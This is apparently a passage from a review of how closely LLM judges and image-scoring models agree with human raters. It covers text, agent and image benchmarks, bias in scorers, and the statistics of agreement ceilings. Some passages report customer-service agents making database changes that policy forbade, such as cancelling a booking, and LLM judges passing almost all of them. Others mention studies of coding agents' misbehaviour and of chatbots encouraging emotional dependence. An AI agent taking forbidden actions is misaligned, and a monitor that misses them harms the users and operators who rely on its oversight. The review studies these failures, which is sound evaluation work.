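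The human upper bound is the average agreement between one rater and the combined verdict of all the raters. It is too high because each rater's own label is part of the combined verdict. If three people scored chat replies at random, each person's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 (1/√3) with the average of the three. The upper bound for the scaled ratings in Topical Chat is 0.56, and the raters' Krippendorff's alpha is 0.08. If a judge scores near zero against such labels, the cause may be disagreement among the raters rather than errors by the judge.

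On the scaled datasets, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that language models also pick up. However, the two groups mostly rated different things. Non-experts judged news summaries and whether a reply fitted a conversation, while experts judged translations and chains of reasoning. When both groups rate the same items, a judge can agree more with the experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores for summaries correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' scores and 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers'.

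The same problem also affects the survey's finding that models agree with people more about human-written than machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues connect this finding to evidence that language models favor their own output. But the human-written items include grammar tests and the machine-written ones include long summaries, so the difference in tasks alone could produce the gap.

Asking the models to reason step by step, showing them examples and rewording the instructions didn't help consistently. The main runs date from June 2024, so current models would probably score higher on many of these tasks.

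### Recent results

Newer studies differ just as much. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with experts on plans for machine-learning research. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on AI agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. The table also includes the two small local models that scored answers too high in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*.

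| Study | What people judged | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, September 2026 | 300 short answers, nine raters | LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Pearson 0.28 and 0.34, Spearman 0.26 and 0.30 |
| Goel and colleagues, December 2025 | Two research plans for each of 100 goals, three experts per goal | Majority vote of three leading models | 69% agreement, kappa 0.30 |
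| Li and colleagues, May 2026 | Medical text and images, experts | Various | Median kappa 0.78 in ten studies |
| Im, November 2026 | Forbidden actions by customer-service agents, two annotators | LLM reading the transcript | Passed 10 or 11 of 11 |

The rows differ in task, raters, judge and measure, so comparing them can't show which of these differences affects agreement. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence.

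### Facts, taste and what the judge can check

The study of local judges supports the usual expectation that judges do better on facts than on taste. On factual questions, the correlation with human scores was 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.68 for Qwen, but on writing it was only 0.16 and 0.13. Noise in the human scores can't explain the low figures, because the scores of any two of the nine raters had an average correlation of 0.97. Mathematics also has definite answers, but LLaMA's correlation there was 0.03, against 0.51 for Qwen, which suggests that a definite answer helps only if the judge can work it out.

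These numbers are limited evidence because each category has only 60 answers, all written by a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. That model is tiny and very old, and judging its output may be unlike judging a modern chatbot's. The correlations of 0.97 between human raters are also unusually high for open-ended text, perhaps because many of the answers were obviously bad.

The healthcare review has a similar contrast, but between studies. A judge that checked 13,290 separate claims in hospital summaries agreed with experts 89% of the time. Judges of mental-health counseling, where the rubric uses more subjective language, agreed 73% of the time. Fine distinctions between technical labels can be as hard for a judge as subjective judgments. The lowest agreement in the review, 66%, was on a task where GPT-5.2 had to say whether a link between two biomedical terms was correct, too broad,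 too narrow or wrong.

Nobody can fully check a research plan without carrying it out. Goel and colleagues had a model write plans for research goals before and after extra training, and experts chose between the two versions. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority on 75% of goals, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 74%, but with a kappa of 0.27, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 50%, with a kappa of 0.08. Each percentage is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A vote among the three judges gave lower agreement with the experts than GPT-5-Thinking alone.

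The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their comparisons, so a program that always chose that plan would have matched them about as often as the judges' vote did. The experts also often disagreed with each other, and all three preferred the same plan for only 33 goals. If each had picked the trained model's plan at random 70% of the time, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals, although tied scores may have lowered the actual count.

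Goel and colleagues report that agreement was generally higher on objective criteria than on subjective ones. GPT-5-Thinking's raw agreement with the experts was 84% on whether a plan met the stated requirements and 66% on how clear it was to carry out, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.33 on both. Chance agreement was higher on requirements because the experts favored the trained model's plan 77% of the time on that criterion, compared with 44% on clarity.

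Im's study is the clearest case of a judge missing something that could be checked. It used tau2-bench, a simulation in which an agent talks to a customer and can change a database, for example by canceling a booking. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im recorded 2,160 conversations and had an LLM judge pass or fail each one from the transcript. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

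Two people also labeled 120 of the conversations, because that scoring is not a human label. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade. In Im's main example, the agent cancels a reservation when it should have refused, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11, and giving it the policy document or the full transcript made no difference. The sample is small, but a judge that usually caught forbidden changes would almost never miss ten of 11.

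A simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model. It compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened. Comparing the judge with this rule is a little unfair to the judge, because the rule relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a real company wouldn't have that key.

Judges of coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* had trouble with a similar check, whether an agent had followed its instructions, which meant tracking every action through a long log. They agreed strongly with people on which files the agent had read and whether it had left its environment intact.

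### Clearer instructions and reference answers

The best evidence that clear instructions raise agreement comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes/no coding task from each of 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns a given topic. The three researchers and 13 language models labeled 100 texts per task using the same written codebook, and the researchers did not discuss hard cases. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The models agreed less with the researchers on tasks where the researchers disagreed more among themselves.

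When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement increased among people and between people and the more capable models. Some of the judges' apparent errors therefore come from unclear instructions. However, the researchers were not specialists in the 14 subjects. GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, also helped draft the codebooks, which may have made the wording unusually easy for language models to follow.

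Breaking a judgment into specific items seems to help with agents as well. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning checked agents' work against a rubric and agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 for the rubric items in 100 runs of phone-using agents. These results are far better than Im's, but the tasks and judges also differed, so the rubrics may explain only part of the difference.

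Judges can disagree with experts even when they have a detailed rubric. Goel and colleagues gave each research goal ten specific requirements, and the judges' kappas with the experts on whether a plan satisfied them were only 0.10 to 0.25. Almost all the disagreement was over requirements that the experts passed and the judges failed. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' fails but only 22% to 49% of their passes. The experts tended to give credit for an imperfect attempt, and the judges did not. A sentence about partial credit in the instructions might have prevented much of the disagreement.

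Reference answers probably help judges agree with people, though none of these studies isolates their effect. Han and colleagues' judges had reference answers, and most of them agreed closely with experts. But extra information can also make a judge reject correct work. A stronger judge in Im's study missed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it had only the transcript. Given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also marked most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly as failures.

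Information in the prompt can also inflate agreement. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had judges and people score whether two database entries described the same thing. When the prompt revealed which pairs really matched, the judges' scores correlated 0.86 to 0.92 with the human scores overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the matching pairs. A judge could achieve much of the high overall correlation by repeating the answers in the prompt. The lower figures somewhat understate agreement, though, because people gave the matching pairs 9.8 on average, so there was little variation in their scores for the judges to match.

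### Stronger judges and harder material

On that task, agreement increased with the strength of the judge, with a kappa of 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. Im also found that stronger models did better, as did Nakamura and colleagues. Since each study kept the task fixed, this is fairly good evidence that stronger judges agree more with people. But the stronger model isn't always the better judge for a particular task. On DICES, GPT-4o was further from the human raters than the much weaker Command R+, and on research plans one leading model matched the experts far more often than another.

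Specialist subjects do not always lower agreement. In the healthcare review, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88 with experts on the quality of medical images, and GPT-4o-mini had 0.87 on personal advice about longevity. The lowest of the ten kappas was 0.59, for DeepSeek-V3 on educational dialogues and discharge summaries, where raw agreement was 80%.

Material that has been altered or built to mislead lowers agreement more consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked ordinary medical concepts, and 0.24 when researchers had perturbed the concepts. In JUDGE-BENCH, bad answers written to fool a judge cut Mixtral-8x22B's kappa from 0.72 to 0.20. A developer who tests a judge only on ordinary answers could miss this weakness.

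There is less evidence on how judges perform in languages other than English. Li and colleagues cite one study in which judges performed worse in Kinyarwanda than in English and cost more to run. Most of the studies they reviewed and most of the datasets in JUDGE-BENCH were in English, so the usual figures are little help in predicting how a judge would perform in a language with less training data.

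### When researchers validate their own judge

Much of the encouraging evidence comes from papers whose own results depend on the judge being accurate. Typically, researchers build a benchmark, score it with an LLM judge, and compare the judge with people on a small sample. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of harmful social behavior by chatbots, such as encouraging emotional dependence. On 90 items, the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). With a sample that small, a rough calculation puts the judge's true kappa anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.86. The benchmark uses the same judge for some 82,000 verdicts on 26 models.

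Small samples would matter less if researchers reported every check they ran. A failed check can easily go unreported, because researchers naturally respond by changing the prompt or the judge and trying again. That is good practice as long as the final check uses new items. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compared five judges with human ratings of 200 dialogues and adopted GPT-5. The judge that agrees best with people on one sample will usually agree a little less on the next, because part of its lead was luck.

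The choice of comparison can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the combined ratings of three people correlated 0.85 with the combined ratings of the judges, while the ratings of any two individual people correlated 0.77 on average. Combining three people's ratings removes some of the noise, and only the first figure used combined ratings. The two figures therefore don't show that the judges agreed with people better than people agreed with one another.

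*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, but its conclusion is too favorable to the judge. It used four labels for what a chatbot did with its claim after a user disagreed. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, which the researchers take as a sign that the distinction itself is hard. But in cases where both people had chosen the same label, which should have been easy, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the labels into "kept" and "dropped", the figure was 85.2%.

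*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) provides a firmer check by comparing its judges with five experts. The judges' kappas were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. The 0.84 is for a five-level score. The judge and the experts matched exactly on that score only 66.7% of the time, but this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

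These problems also affect the healthcare review. Its median kappa of 0.78 comes from ten of the 134 studies, and its summaries of raw agreement and correlation cover 13 each, so at least 98 studies are in none of the three. Researchers had more reason to report a figure when their judges agreed well with experts, so 0.78 is probably higher than a typical medical judge would achieve.

Papers that depend on a judge tend to report higher agreement than papers that set out to test judges, such as Im's and Bavaresco and colleagues'. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from that dependence, because the papers testing judges also chose harder tasks and sometimes used weaker models. Some researchers do report low agreement for judges they relied on. Goel and colleagues, for example, reported a kappa of 0.30.

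## How far judges of images agree with people

Automated judges of images agree with human labels at rates from about chance (50%) to roughly 86%. The low figures come mostly from small scorers choosing between two good pictures from recent generators, and the high ones come from large LLM judges that check a picture against one stated requirement at a time.

### Fit to the prompt

Kasaei and colleagues tested how well 12 scorers rate a picture's fit to its prompt. They took 2,400 pictures and their human ratings from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark whose prompts cover eight categories. The pictures came from six generators that are all old by current standards, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. The table gives each scorer's Spearman correlation with the human ratings, and the last column averages the eight categories.

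| Scorer | Color | Shape | Texture | Number | 2D position | 3D position | Other relations | Complex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| DA Score | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DSG | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
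| B-VQA | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
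| Aesthetic Score | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

No scorer leads in every category. DA Score, which checks whether each object has the attributes the prompt gives it, is best on color, and ImageReward is best on shape and texture. TIFA leads on number, DSG on three-dimensional position, and HPS on other relations, such as a man holding a guitar. VQAScore leads only on two-dimensional position and complex prompts but has the highest average, so it would be a sensible default for mixed prompts like these.

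Some of the leads are too small to matter, such as DSG's lead of 0.01 over HPS on three-dimensional position. If the pictures are split evenly among the categories, each category has 300, and a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way. VQAScore's lead over TIFA on complex prompts, 0.64 to 0.52, is more likely to be real.

Aesthetic Score and CLIP-IQA do badly because they rate the picture without considering the prompt. PickScore's low average is also a slightly unfair measure, since PickScore was trained on people's preferences, not on ratings of how well the picture fits the prompt.

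### Choosing between two pictures

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on preferences between the outputs of much newer models. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making a picture from text, editing a picture, writing an answer that mixes text and pictures, and reasoning about pictures. For the first three tasks, three professional raters compared each pair on a seven-point scale without knowing which models had produced it. For reasoning, raters checked whether the steps behind each answer were correct.

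The scores on the first three tasks depend heavily on how the researchers filtered the pairs. Before any person rated a pair, nine LLM judges compared it in both orders, and the researchers dropped it if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Removing these easy pairs lowers the judges' accuracy. After the rating, the researchers dropped pairs on which the raters were far apart, tied or had only a weak preference. About half of the rated pairs remained, and the raters agree closely on them because of this filtering.

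| Judge | Picture from text | Editing | Mixed text and pictures | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with one another | 95.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | – | – | – |
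| PickScore | 58.6% | – | – | – |
| VQAScore | 58.3% | – | – | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | – | – | – |
| CLIPScore | 51.0% | – | – | – |

The gap between 74% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95% for people is therefore wider than it would be on ordinary pairs. If a third of the original pairs were easy and Gemini 3 Pro would have got 95% of those right, its accuracy on all the original pairs would be about 81%. The filter may also have helped Gemini 3 Pro slightly relative to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two were among the nine judges that picked out the easy pairs, so the filter was more likely to remove pairs they would have got right. Hu and colleagues argue that the 90% threshold keeps such effects small.

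The older scorers did very badly, even allowing for the filter. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy is uncertain by about three points, so CLIPScore can't be distinguished from guessing and ImageReward is barely better. Training on human preferences helps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, reached only 50.4% when the researchers just prompted it to judge, while HPSv3, which is built on it, reached 60.2%, about level with GPT-4o.

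Judges agreed with people less often when both images came from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of those pairs and on 79.7% of pairs from different generators. The lower figure is the relevant one for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, where a judge compares outputs of a single model.

Most of the errors seem to be systematic, since taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by only about a percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for the Qwen3 models. One such error is a preference for answers that contain pictures. On reasoning pairs in which only one answer had a picture, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with the picture, and 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only answer.

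### Older judges and newer generators

The older scorers do better on older pictures. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, ran several of them on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between two generated pictures. PickScore picked the preferred picture 74.8% of the time, HPSv2 67.0%, ImageReward 64.6% and CLIP 64.3%. Every one of them scored 10 to 16 points lower on Hu and colleagues' pairs. (CLIP's result here is also a surprise, since *ImageReward* (2023), the paper that introduced that scorer, reported beating CLIP by 38.6% at predicting human preferences.)

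Hu and colleagues suggest that scorers trained on pictures from around the time of Stable Diffusion 2.1 are less accurate on newer ones. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate this cause from two others. Their filter also removed easy pairs, and PickScore had the advantage of being trained on other Pick-a-Pic choices.

GenEval, a popular 2023 benchmark, has 553 simple prompts about objects, colors, numbers and positions. It checks pictures with an object detector and uses CLIP to identify colors. When it came out, its verdicts matched human ones on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the human raters were unanimous. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the same prompts and judge with eight different generators. They collected 23,226 new human labels and compared the share of pictures that people passed with the share that GenEval passed.

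| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap, in points | Gap if error rates were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 | 8.2 |
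| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 | 9.4 |

An error of 17.7 points is several times larger than the gains of two or three points that papers on image generators often report on GenEval. It also changes the ranking, since GenEval places Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people place it ahead of Bagel and about level with Qwen-Image.

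Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift" and attribute it to changes in how generated pictures look. However, some of the gap would appear even if GenEval were as accurate as before, because it wrongly fails some correct pictures and a better generator makes more correct pictures. The last column of the table roughly estimates this effect by assuming that GenEval always passes 89% of correct pictures and fails 88% of incorrect ones. These rates roughly reproduce the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3. They account for most of the gap for Bagel and Qwen-Image but only about half of it for Flux and Gemini, so GenEval probably did become less accurate on those two. One likely reason is that its detector was trained on photographs in which, for example, a dining table usually has chairs or people around it, so it can miss a table that stands alone.

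In a further experiment, Kamath and colleagues found better evidence of drift. They ran VQAScore on three successive versions of the vision-language model Qwen, released between August 2024 and September 2025. They measured AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC does not depend on what share of the pictures are correct. Each version did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones.

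The decline was smaller when the researchers asked Qwen a separate question about each element of the prompt and combined the probabilities of the right answers. This method, Soft-TIFA, had an AUROC of 94.5% with the newest Qwen, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Soft-TIFA may also drift over time.

More recently, *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them. That fits the human results, but GPT-5.5 is also an automated judge, and the check left out pictures that GenEval had passed.

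### Small scorers and large LLM judges

Large judges do not beat small scorers on everything, at least among older models. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds on pairs of pictures in which one was better for a reason human experts had verified. The first four columns of results give pairwise accuracy, and all but the third leave out pairs the judge scored as a tie.

| Judge | Fit to prompt | Safety | Safety, ties as errors | Distortion | Equal scores across groups |
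|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1% | 41.3% | 18.8% | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 38.7% | 24.9% | 81.8% | 40.9% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 89.6% | 31.0% |
| CLIPScore | 59.5% | 33.3% | 12.7% | 68.4% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.8% | 50.2% | 24.8% | 51.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 95.1% | 13.1% | 96.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 100.0% | 35.3% | 98.7% | 65.8% |
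| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9% | 78.9% | 13.4% | 70.4% | 57.7% |

HPSv2.1 was as good as the best LLM judge on fit to the prompt. On safety, all four small scorers chose the unsafe picture more often than the safe one, probably because they measure how well a picture matches its prompt. The researchers made many of the pairs by taking a prompt for a violent or disturbing picture and removing its most toxic words to get the safe version. If the scorer sees the original prompt, the unsafe picture is the closer match.

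GPT-4o scored 100% on safety because it never preferred an unsafe picture, but it gave both pictures the same score on about two-thirds of the pairs. It would not help a developer choose between the pictures in those pairs.

The last column measures how often a judge gives nearly equal scores to two pictures of different people, not how often it agrees with human labels. Chen and colleagues showed each judge pictures of people who differed in age, race, gender and other traits, and asked how likely each person was to have a given occupation or education. A judge that gave every picture the same score would therefore score 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which leads the column, did little better than chance on the other tests and tied on more than half of the prompt-fit pairs.

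The researchers also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six of the judges and had people rank the resulting models. The rankings were broadly similar to the accuracy results. The model tuned on feedback from HPSv2.1 had the best average rank for fit to the prompt but the worst for safety, where the model tuned on feedback from Gemini Ultra ranked best. An expanded version of *MJ-Bench* by Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) adds tests of composition and visualization and reaches the same conclusion about small scorers and large judges.

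### Qualities that people and judges weigh differently

A judge can agree moderately well with people overall while relying on different features of the picture. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026), more than 40 AI researchers compared pictures from 14 open generators. They used a five-step scale to record their preference overall and on each of six qualities, including style, anatomy and whether the picture contained the requested objects.

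PickScore had the highest correlation with people's overall preferences, at 0.50, and GPT-4o was next at 0.46. Their kappas were only 0.16 and 0.18. Kappa here counts a rating of "slightly better" and one of "much better" as a complete disagreement, so the correlations are the fairer measure.

The LLM judges agreed with people most about the requested objects, where GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50. This quality was the least related to people's overall preference, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall preference depended heavily on it. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people don't care much about the requested objects. Alternatively, both pictures may usually have contained them, leaving people to decide on other grounds.

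The judges failed most clearly on anatomy. The researchers rendered 50,000 human figures from a 3D model, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways. A human checker labeled 78.2% of a sample correctly. GPT-4o got 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, which is close to guessing, and even a model trained for the task reached only 57.6%. The judges often called running or kicking poses impossible. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles but judged the poses no more accurately. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

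Ba and colleagues describe a different problem, which is that scorers mark down pictures with a lot of detail. They approximate the CLIP score as

score ≈ I(shared) / √( I(prompt) × [ I(shared) + I(extra) ] )

where I(shared) is the information that the picture and prompt have in common, and I(extra) is everything else in the picture. If a prompt has 4 units of information and the picture contains all 4 plus 12 more, the score is 0.50. With 32 more, the score falls to 0.33, although the picture still contains everything the prompt asked for.

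Ba and colleagues had a language model add detail to 800 prompts, made pictures from both versions with six generators, and scored all the pictures against the original prompts. CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all gave the pictures from the detailed prompts lower average scores for every generator. Many of the drops were tiny, such as from 22.03 to 22.01 for PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The paper reports no human choices between these pictures, so the idea that people would prefer the detailed ones is an assumption.

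The penalty also seems easy to outweigh. When Ba and colleagues paired a picture that people had chosen in Pick-a-Pic with a detailed one from a stronger generator, PickScore scored the detailed one higher 75% of the time. Their own scorer did so 100% of the time, but they had trained it to rank such pictures highest. On pairs that people had judged, their scorer agreed with the human choice 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

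A test with ten raters and 300 prompts gives better evidence for the new scorer. In 71% of comparisons, the raters preferred pictures from a generator tuned on the new scorer to pictures from one tuned on PickScore. This is a good reason to think the new scorer is useful for training, even though it predicts people's choices in Pick-a-Pic less well than PickScore does.

### Demographic bias

Image scores also depend on who is in the picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited scorers both as judges and as targets for generators to optimize. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest. The researchers then used ReNO, a method that raises a picture's score by adjusting the random noise the generator starts from. When they optimized for HPS or ImageReward, pictures of people of various races converged on pictures of White people.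 Optimizing for PickScore raised the rate of sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects.

Such a bias is hard to measure reliably with edited photographs. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) edited skin tone within single pictures and found that the scorer penalized changes to the original pixels in any direction, so a lower score after an edit may be due to the editing instead of the skin tone. This penalty doesn't explain why the pictures in Magid and colleagues' experiment converged on one group, because the generator in that experiment produced new pictures instead of editing existing ones.

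Some bias comes from the human labels. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that human raters favor attractive faces and that scorers trained on human preferences do too. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its raters' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. A scorer that matched such raters perfectly would have the same bias, so higher agreement does not prevent it.

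### Harder pictures or noisier labels

Human labels of which picture people prefer are noisy. Hu and colleagues had to drop about half of their rated pairs to get labels that people clearly agreed on. But noise doesn't seem to be the main reason for the judges' low scores. Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students rate some of the material that AI researchers had also rated. The two groups' ratings correlated between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the quality being rated, while no judge did better than about 0.50.

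People agree more closely about whether a picture fits its prompt. Kamath and colleagues' three raters all gave the same verdict on 85.1% of the GenEval pictures. Labels for pictures are not always noisier than labels for text. When Lin and colleagues had people rate fit from 1 to 5 for GenAI-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, compared with 0.08 for scaled ratings of chat replies in JUDGE-BENCH.

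*UniGenBench++* (2025) offers the most direct comparison of judges with people on how well images fit their prompts. It breaks each prompt into specific points to check. On 1,200 of these checks, one person agreed with the consensus of the other raters 94.8% of the time (kappa 0.78). Gemini disagreed with the human consensus on 168, which implies 86% agreement, about nine points below the person. A second evaluator, which can run offline, reached 83% (kappa 0.57). Judges of text often come closer to people. GPT-4 matched people on MT-Bench slightly more often than people matched one another, and the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* was only about two points behind.

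The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but pictures are probably harder for current judges, and noise in the human labels probably adds to the problem mainly on questions of taste. The causes of Gemini's 168 disagreements support this reading. More than half involved how objects were combined or related, which is also where Kasaei and colleagues found several scorers weakest. Another 21% involved borderline visual evidence, where people might also hesitate.

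## How human disagreement limits any agreement score

When people give the same borderline picture different labels, no judge can match all of them. The agreement ceiling, the highest agreement a perfect judge could reach, is therefore usually below 100%. It depends on how much people disagree and how many of them labeled each item.

Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B on every pair in a test. The best a judge can do is choose A every time. If the test compares each verdict with the choice of one random person, that judge will be right 75% of the time, and no extra skill would raise the figure. Two random people agree less often:

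0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Suppose that for every pair of answers, 75% of people prefer one and 25% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random then agree 62.5% of the time, and a judge can match a random person's label at most 75% of the time, by always picking the majority's answer. A judge that scores 68% is therefore more than five points above human agreement and seven points below the ceiling. If it picks the majority's answer on a share q of the pairs, its accuracy is 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), so at 68%, q is 0.86. The judge picks the less popular answer 14% of the time, compared with 25% for a random person.

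In real tests, people are nearly unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on others. If two people agree at a rate h, the ceiling on a judge's agreement with one person lies between h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2. It reaches the top of that range when every pair has the same split, and the bottom when people are unanimous on some pairs and split 50–50 on the rest. On MT-Bench, two people agreed 81% of the time with ties left out, which puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, so we can't tell from these figures whether it was about as good as possible or had room to improve.

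Comparing the judge with a majority vote raises the ceiling on agreement. In the 75% example, the ceiling rises to 84% when three people vote and 90% when five do.

### Ratings and the size of the panel

For ratings, write a person's score as x = t + e. Here t is the average that the item would get from an unlimited number of similar raters, and e is how far this person's rating is from it. If e is unrelated to t and to other people's deviations, the variance of x is Var(t) + Var(e). The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from t:

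R = Var(t) / Var(x)

A perfect judge would output t. The covariance of t and x is Var(t), so the judge's correlation with one person is

Var(t) / √(Var(t) × Var(x)) = √R

Two people's ratings have only t in common, so they correlate at R. If R is 0.49, a judge's ratings can correlate with one person's at 0.70 at most. As with pairs, a judge can agree with a person better than another person does and still be far from perfect.

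Averaging the ratings of k people divides the variance of e by k. The reliability of the average follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Dividing a judge's correlation with the panel by √R_k, known as the correction for attenuation, estimates the judge's correlation with t. In an invented example, individual raters correlate at 0.40 with one another, and a judge correlates at 0.60 with the average of three. R_3 is then 0.67, the ceiling √R_3 is 0.82, and the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.82, or 0.73. The same judge's raw correlation would change with the size of the panel.

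| Raters per item | Reliability | Ceiling | This judge's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Some versions of the correction also divide by the square root of the judge's own reliability. This would mislead a developer who plans to use single scores from a noisy judge, because those scores will still contain the noise.

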